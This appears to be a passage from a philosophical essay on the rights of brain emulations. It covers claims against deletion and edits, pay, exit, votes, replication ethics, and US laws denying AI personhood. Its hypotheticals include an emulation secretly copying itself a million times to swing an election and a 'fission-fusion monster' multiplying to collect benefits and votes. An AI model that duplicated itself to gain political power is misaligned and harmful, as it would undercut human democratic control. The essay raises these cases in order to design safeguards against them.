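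Schwitzgebel and Garza compare this to Ana and Vijay, who have a son and give him eight happy years. On his ninth birthday they decide they would prefer a boat, can't find anyone else to take him, and kill him painlessly. The couple say they would never have had him if they had known they would have to support him until he was eighteen, which is plainly no excuse. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that makers owe their creations *more* than they owe strangers, because they are responsible for the welfare of anyone they make and partly responsible for whether the features they chose make her miserable. The same goes for anyone who buys such a being and starts it running.

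They consider parents, employers and gods as models for this relationship. Parenthood is an imperfect model for Ines-0 because she has an adult's judgement from the start. But she depends on the company more completely than a child depends on its parents, since the company controls her surroundings and can return her to an earlier state. The company has a stronger duty to Ines-2, because it chose some of her motives as well as deciding to run her.

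Market pressure, though, would favor short lives. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that an owner could delete an obsolete mind and immediately run the newest edition on the same hardware. Many digital minds might then start out mature and able to live for centuries, but die within weeks. They suggest that such minds could have an especially strong claim to resources, because dying young is a great loss when a long life was possible.

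### Edits, pay and the freedom to leave

Only a person can have a veto over edits, because a being can't give or refuse consent to something it can't understand. Ines-0, Ines-1 and Ines-2 all have this veto. Ines-3 probably can't consider whether she would like a different character, so she is owed only what a vet owes a cat, that any changes be for her benefit.

Shulman and Bostrom partly defend choosing a digital mind's preferences. A programmer who builds a mind from nothing has to give it some preferences, and there may be no obvious default, so it seems reasonable to choose ones with good consequences. That defence might cover Dora, the mind designed from scratch, but Ines's emulation has a default, because she will want what Ines wanted if the company does nothing.

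A promise not to edit an emulation may not be enough. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) counts someone as extremely vulnerable to you if she needs something to flourish, only you can provide it, and you are free to withhold it. Emulations fit this description well, because anyone with access to the computer running them could erase, alter or secretly copy them.

Chomanski imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child if a man called Balthasar holds a remote control that can change the child's moods and intelligence or kill the child. It would be permissible for Balthasar to accept in a world where everyone always acts justly, but not in a world of sadists. Since real people are somewhere in between, Chomanski thinks the answer depends mainly on institutions, and he prefers several competing ones to a single central authority. For Ines-0, this might mean an independent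 body has to approve any change to her file.

Competition would also help her leave. Ines-0 runs on her employer's hardware, so unlike a living translator, she could be switched off if she resigned. She needs another host that will run her. The company also has to hand over her file and keep no copy, otherwise it could accept her resignation and put a duplicate to work.

To claim pay and the freedom to leave, an emulation must understand enough to make an agreement and end it. Ines-2 has these claims even if she is happy to waive them. But pay at the market rate might be low. Shulman and Bostrom describe owners copying minds until wages barely cover the cost of the hardware. An emulation in that market could never save enough to stop working, so she would need a minimum wage, a limit on copying, or some income that didn't depend on her job. Ines-3 has no use for wages or resignation, but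 someone could spend part of her earnings on keeping her running and appoint a guardian to check that the work isn't distressing her.

### One voter, a million ballots

Voting requires more than personhood. A tourist has full moral status but can't vote in the country she is visiting, because she isn't a member of its political community. Ines-0 could be a member, since she might pay taxes, obey the law and work with people who live there. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, we may have closer social ties to a digital colleague than to a human stranger on the other side of the world.

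Suppose a city has 2 million voters. On the eve of an election, 1.1 million of them support Moreno and 900,000, including Ines-0, support Falk. That night Ines-0 copies herself until there are a million of her. If each of them votes, Falk wins by 1,899,999 to 1,100,000. If running each copy for an hour costs one cent, the victory costs about $10,000, and whoever can afford more computing will win the next election.

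Schwitzgebel and Garza describe a "fission-fusion monster" that can do this without leaving a million people behind. It is one individual on 31 October, and the next day it splits into a million, who all claim unemployment benefit. They vote on 2 November and merge on the 3rd into one being that has a million payments and has helped elect a new government. Nobody knows how to merge emulated brains, but an unscrupulous candidate could delete the extra copies after the count.

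All million copies of Ines-0 have the same moral status as Moreno's supporters, so we can't deny them a full vote each on the grounds of lower status. Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking what rule we would accept if living people could multiply as quickly. If anyone could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, societies would probably limit births, perhaps by issuing permits or making parents deposit enough money to support each child. If people could duplicate themselves, a constitution might require all the copies of a person to share one vote, as Dearnaley also proposes. Falk would then have 900,000 votes again. The rule would apply to anyone who could copy herself, so it doesn't discriminate against Ines-0 for being software.

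Sharing one vote works well on election night, but after thirty years the copies may have different jobs and politics, and a millionth of a vote each would be an insult. Sharing is also unfair if the company made the copies, because Ines-0 would lose most of her vote through no choice of her own. One solution would be to limit copying and give each copy a full vote after a waiting period, as we do with children. The period would have to be measured in calendar years, because at a hundred times normal speed Ines-1 would live through eighteen years in about 66 days.

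Copying causes the same problem for public money. Suppose a government has enough to pay each of its million residents $1,000 a month. If a billion emulations become residents, equal shares fall to about $1 each, which might keep a very cheap emulation running but would not keep a human alive. Giving the money to whoever would benefit most wouldn't help the humans either, since Shulman and Bostrom contrast giving a human one more day of life with giving a digital mind another year.

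Shulman and Bostrom call minds that get far more well-being from the same resources "super-beneficiaries". Ines-0 could become one through low living costs alone, without anyone making her blissfully happy. As a compromise, they consider giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent of everything and humans the remaining 0.01 per cent. If digital minds had made the economy astronomically rich, that small share might give humans at least 90 per cent of what they would want from having it all. Shulman and Bostrom admit it would be harder to ensure that neither side later mistreated the other.

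### Does each identical copy count?

The million voters begin with identical minds, and perhaps a million identical lives aren't worth a million times as much as one. To test this, the physicist Adrian Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, imagines Alice, who is 21 and terminally ill. Someone scans her brain just before she dies. Her emulation will have a long and happy life in a simulated world that is cut off from ours. The simulation is deterministic, so every run of her life is identical. We can either run Alice's emulation $N$ times, or run hers and those of $N-1$ other dying people once each.

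If each life has value $V$ and values add up, both options are worth $NV$, and running Alice repeatedly probably takes fewer resources. Kent describes two intuitions that conflict with this valuation. "Replication inferiority" is the view that $N$ runs of Alice are worth less than $NV$. "Replication futility" is the stronger view that they are worth only $V$, because repeating her life adds nothing for her or for the universe. Kent finds the weaker intuition hard to avoid. He might be glad of an extra year as an emulation, but hardly more grateful to learn that someone would run the same year again elsewhere.

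One defense of futility is that identical runs produce only one set of experiences between them. Kent notes that if experience depends only on how a system processes information, the number of machines may make no difference. It isn't clear how to count the runs either, since we could think of each wire in a computer as several thinner wires side by side. Aaronson similarly asks whether trillions of copied minds in the future would each have their own awareness or all share a single one.

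Kent argues that tiny differences between lives should make only tiny differences to their value. If an identical second run of Alice adds nothing, then a second run that changes one pixel of what she sees adds almost nothing. He warns against applying this to living people, because it could become an excuse for dehumanising groups that someone dislikes.

Kent's example is about whether good lives are worth creating, but it is much harder to believe that extra copies make no difference when they are in pain. Suppose a million identical copies of Ines-0 are in agony. If they share one set of experiences, freeing 999,999 of them would not reduce the total suffering while the last one remained in agony, yet few people would consider it pointless to free them.

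An employer could also rarely appeal to futility. Alice's runs match because nothing from outside reaches them, but copies of Ines-0 who translate different contracts have different experiences from the first sentence. Likewise, Hanson's thousand plumbers each go to a different house. Anyone who owns working copies should count each one's pain in full, even if the copies share one vote.

### Which versions have which claims

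The table leaves out claims that depend on being Ines, such as a claim to her savings.

| Claim | What it rests on | Ines-0 | Ines-1 | Ines-2 | Ines-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against suffering | Sentience | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she can feel bad |
| Against deletion | Sentience; stronger with personhood | Strong | Strong | Strong | Probably weaker |
| To running time | Sentience; stronger with personhood, and strongest against her maker | Yes, at about normal speed | Yes, but not at her extra speed | Yes, at about normal speed | Probably, if her life is good |
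| To refuse edits | Personhood | Yes | Yes | Yes, including an edit that restores her old motives | No, but edits should benefit her |
| To pay and freedom to leave | Personhood | Yes | Yes | Yes, even if she turns them down | No, but she should get her upkeep and a guardian |
| To a vote | Personhood and political membership | If she is a member, with limits on copying | The same, with a waiting period in calendar years | The same, though her employer may decide how she votes | Probably not |

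### If emulations feel nothing

Many philosophers doubt that Ines-0 feels anything, and no test can yet prove them wrong. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Sandberg proposes a precautionary rule that people should assume an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*) and treat it accordingly. Under this rule, an emulated mouse would get the care owed to a laboratory mouse, and Ines-0 would get the care owed to Ines.

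Sandberg acknowledges that this could be expensive. Early emulations will often go wrong, and Carboncopies already lists discarding imperfect ones as an ethical issue. If doctors may not end the life of a person with a severe mental illness, the rule forbids engineers from ending an emulation in the same condition. Laboratories might end up with many emulated "patients" who use a lot of computing power, contribute nothing to research and have no realistic prospect of a cure.

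Suppose laboratories ran 10,000 emulated patients, each costing $1,000 a year. If emulations feel nothing, the laboratories would waste $10 million a year that could have treated living patients. Most of that money would go to meeting the emulations' claim to running time. Storing their files would cost far less and would keep open the chance of a cure, so pausing them seems a reasonable compromise while we don't know whether they feel anything.

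Mistaken sympathy can also lead to people's deaths. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine that ASIMO, a cute walking robot made by Honda, falls off a ship along with a human stranger. The robot cries for help so convincingly that a passenger saves it and lets the stranger drown. Sandberg's rule wouldn't protect ASIMO, which isn't an emulation of anything, but a passenger who followed the rule could make the same mistake if Ines-0 were in a robot body.

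We can reduce these harms by asking for more evidence before granting claims that require more sacrifice from others. Even a small chance that Ines-0 feels pain is a good reason to repair the fault behind her headache, because the repair takes so little effort. That same chance is a much weaker reason to save her instead of a drowning stranger who certainly feels. Giving her a vote also does harm if she feels nothing, because it takes power from people with something at stake, but sharing one vote among all her copies keeps that harm small.

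Sandberg's rule compares an emulation with its original, so it must be extended to cover edited emulations. Ines-3 lacks some of Ines's capacities, and Ines's ability to vote isn't a good enough reason to give Ines-3 a ballot. In the spirit of the rule, we could assume that each capacity survived unless there is good evidence that an edit removed it. The company would then have to show that Ines-3 can't feel frustration before ignoring her apparent frustration.

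Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend avoiding the dilemma by not designing any artificial mind whose moral status is unclear. This policy would probably rule out human emulations for now. It would protect strangers on ships and emulations on servers, but a dying person who hoped to survive by uploading would lose that chance.

### What the law says

Some US states have passed laws that deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence. Idaho passed the first in 2022, and it also excludes environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. Utah followed with the Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), which forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood in eleven kinds of thing, including artificial intelligence, bodies of water and weather.

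Neither law mentions emulations, and Utah's doesn't define artificial intelligence. If the term covers any program that thinks, it covers Ines-0. Her lawyer could argue that her intelligence isn't artificial because engineers copied it from a woman instead of designing it. The state could answer that she is an inanimate object, or at least that she runs on one. She couldn't rely on being human, because the Utah Code defines a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*, and a program isn't one. If she fell outside all eleven categories, this statute wouldn't stop a court from recognising her as a legal person, but it wouldn't make her one either.

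A court also couldn't get around the ban by treating her like a corporation, because "legal personhood" in the Utah Code includes the rights and obligations of both individuals and persons who aren't individuals.

Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient for all purposes of state law. Its definition of artificial intelligence includes any software that can simulate humanlike mental functions such as learning, so it would almost certainly cover Ines-0. If the bill became law, an Ohio judge would have to treat her as feeling nothing.

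Courts may still narrow these laws. In its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), the Nonhuman Rights Project asks a Utah court to find that state's law vague and unconstitutional. The State of Utah (2025) asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the law gives the governor and attorney general, whom the group sued, nothing to enforce.

The law can protect someone without recognizing her as a person. Utah's list also includes nonhuman animals, and every American state punishes cruelty to animals. Utah could similarly make it a crime to torture Ines-0. But without personhood, she still couldn't own her wages, sign a contract with another host or sue a company that edited her.

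If surgeons gradually replaced all of Ines's neurons with chips, as in Chalmers's replacement argument, she would still have human parents and a living human body, so she would presumably still belong to *Homo sapiens* under Utah's definition. She could go on voting and owning her flat, while Ines-0, whose mind might work in exactly the same way, could do neither.
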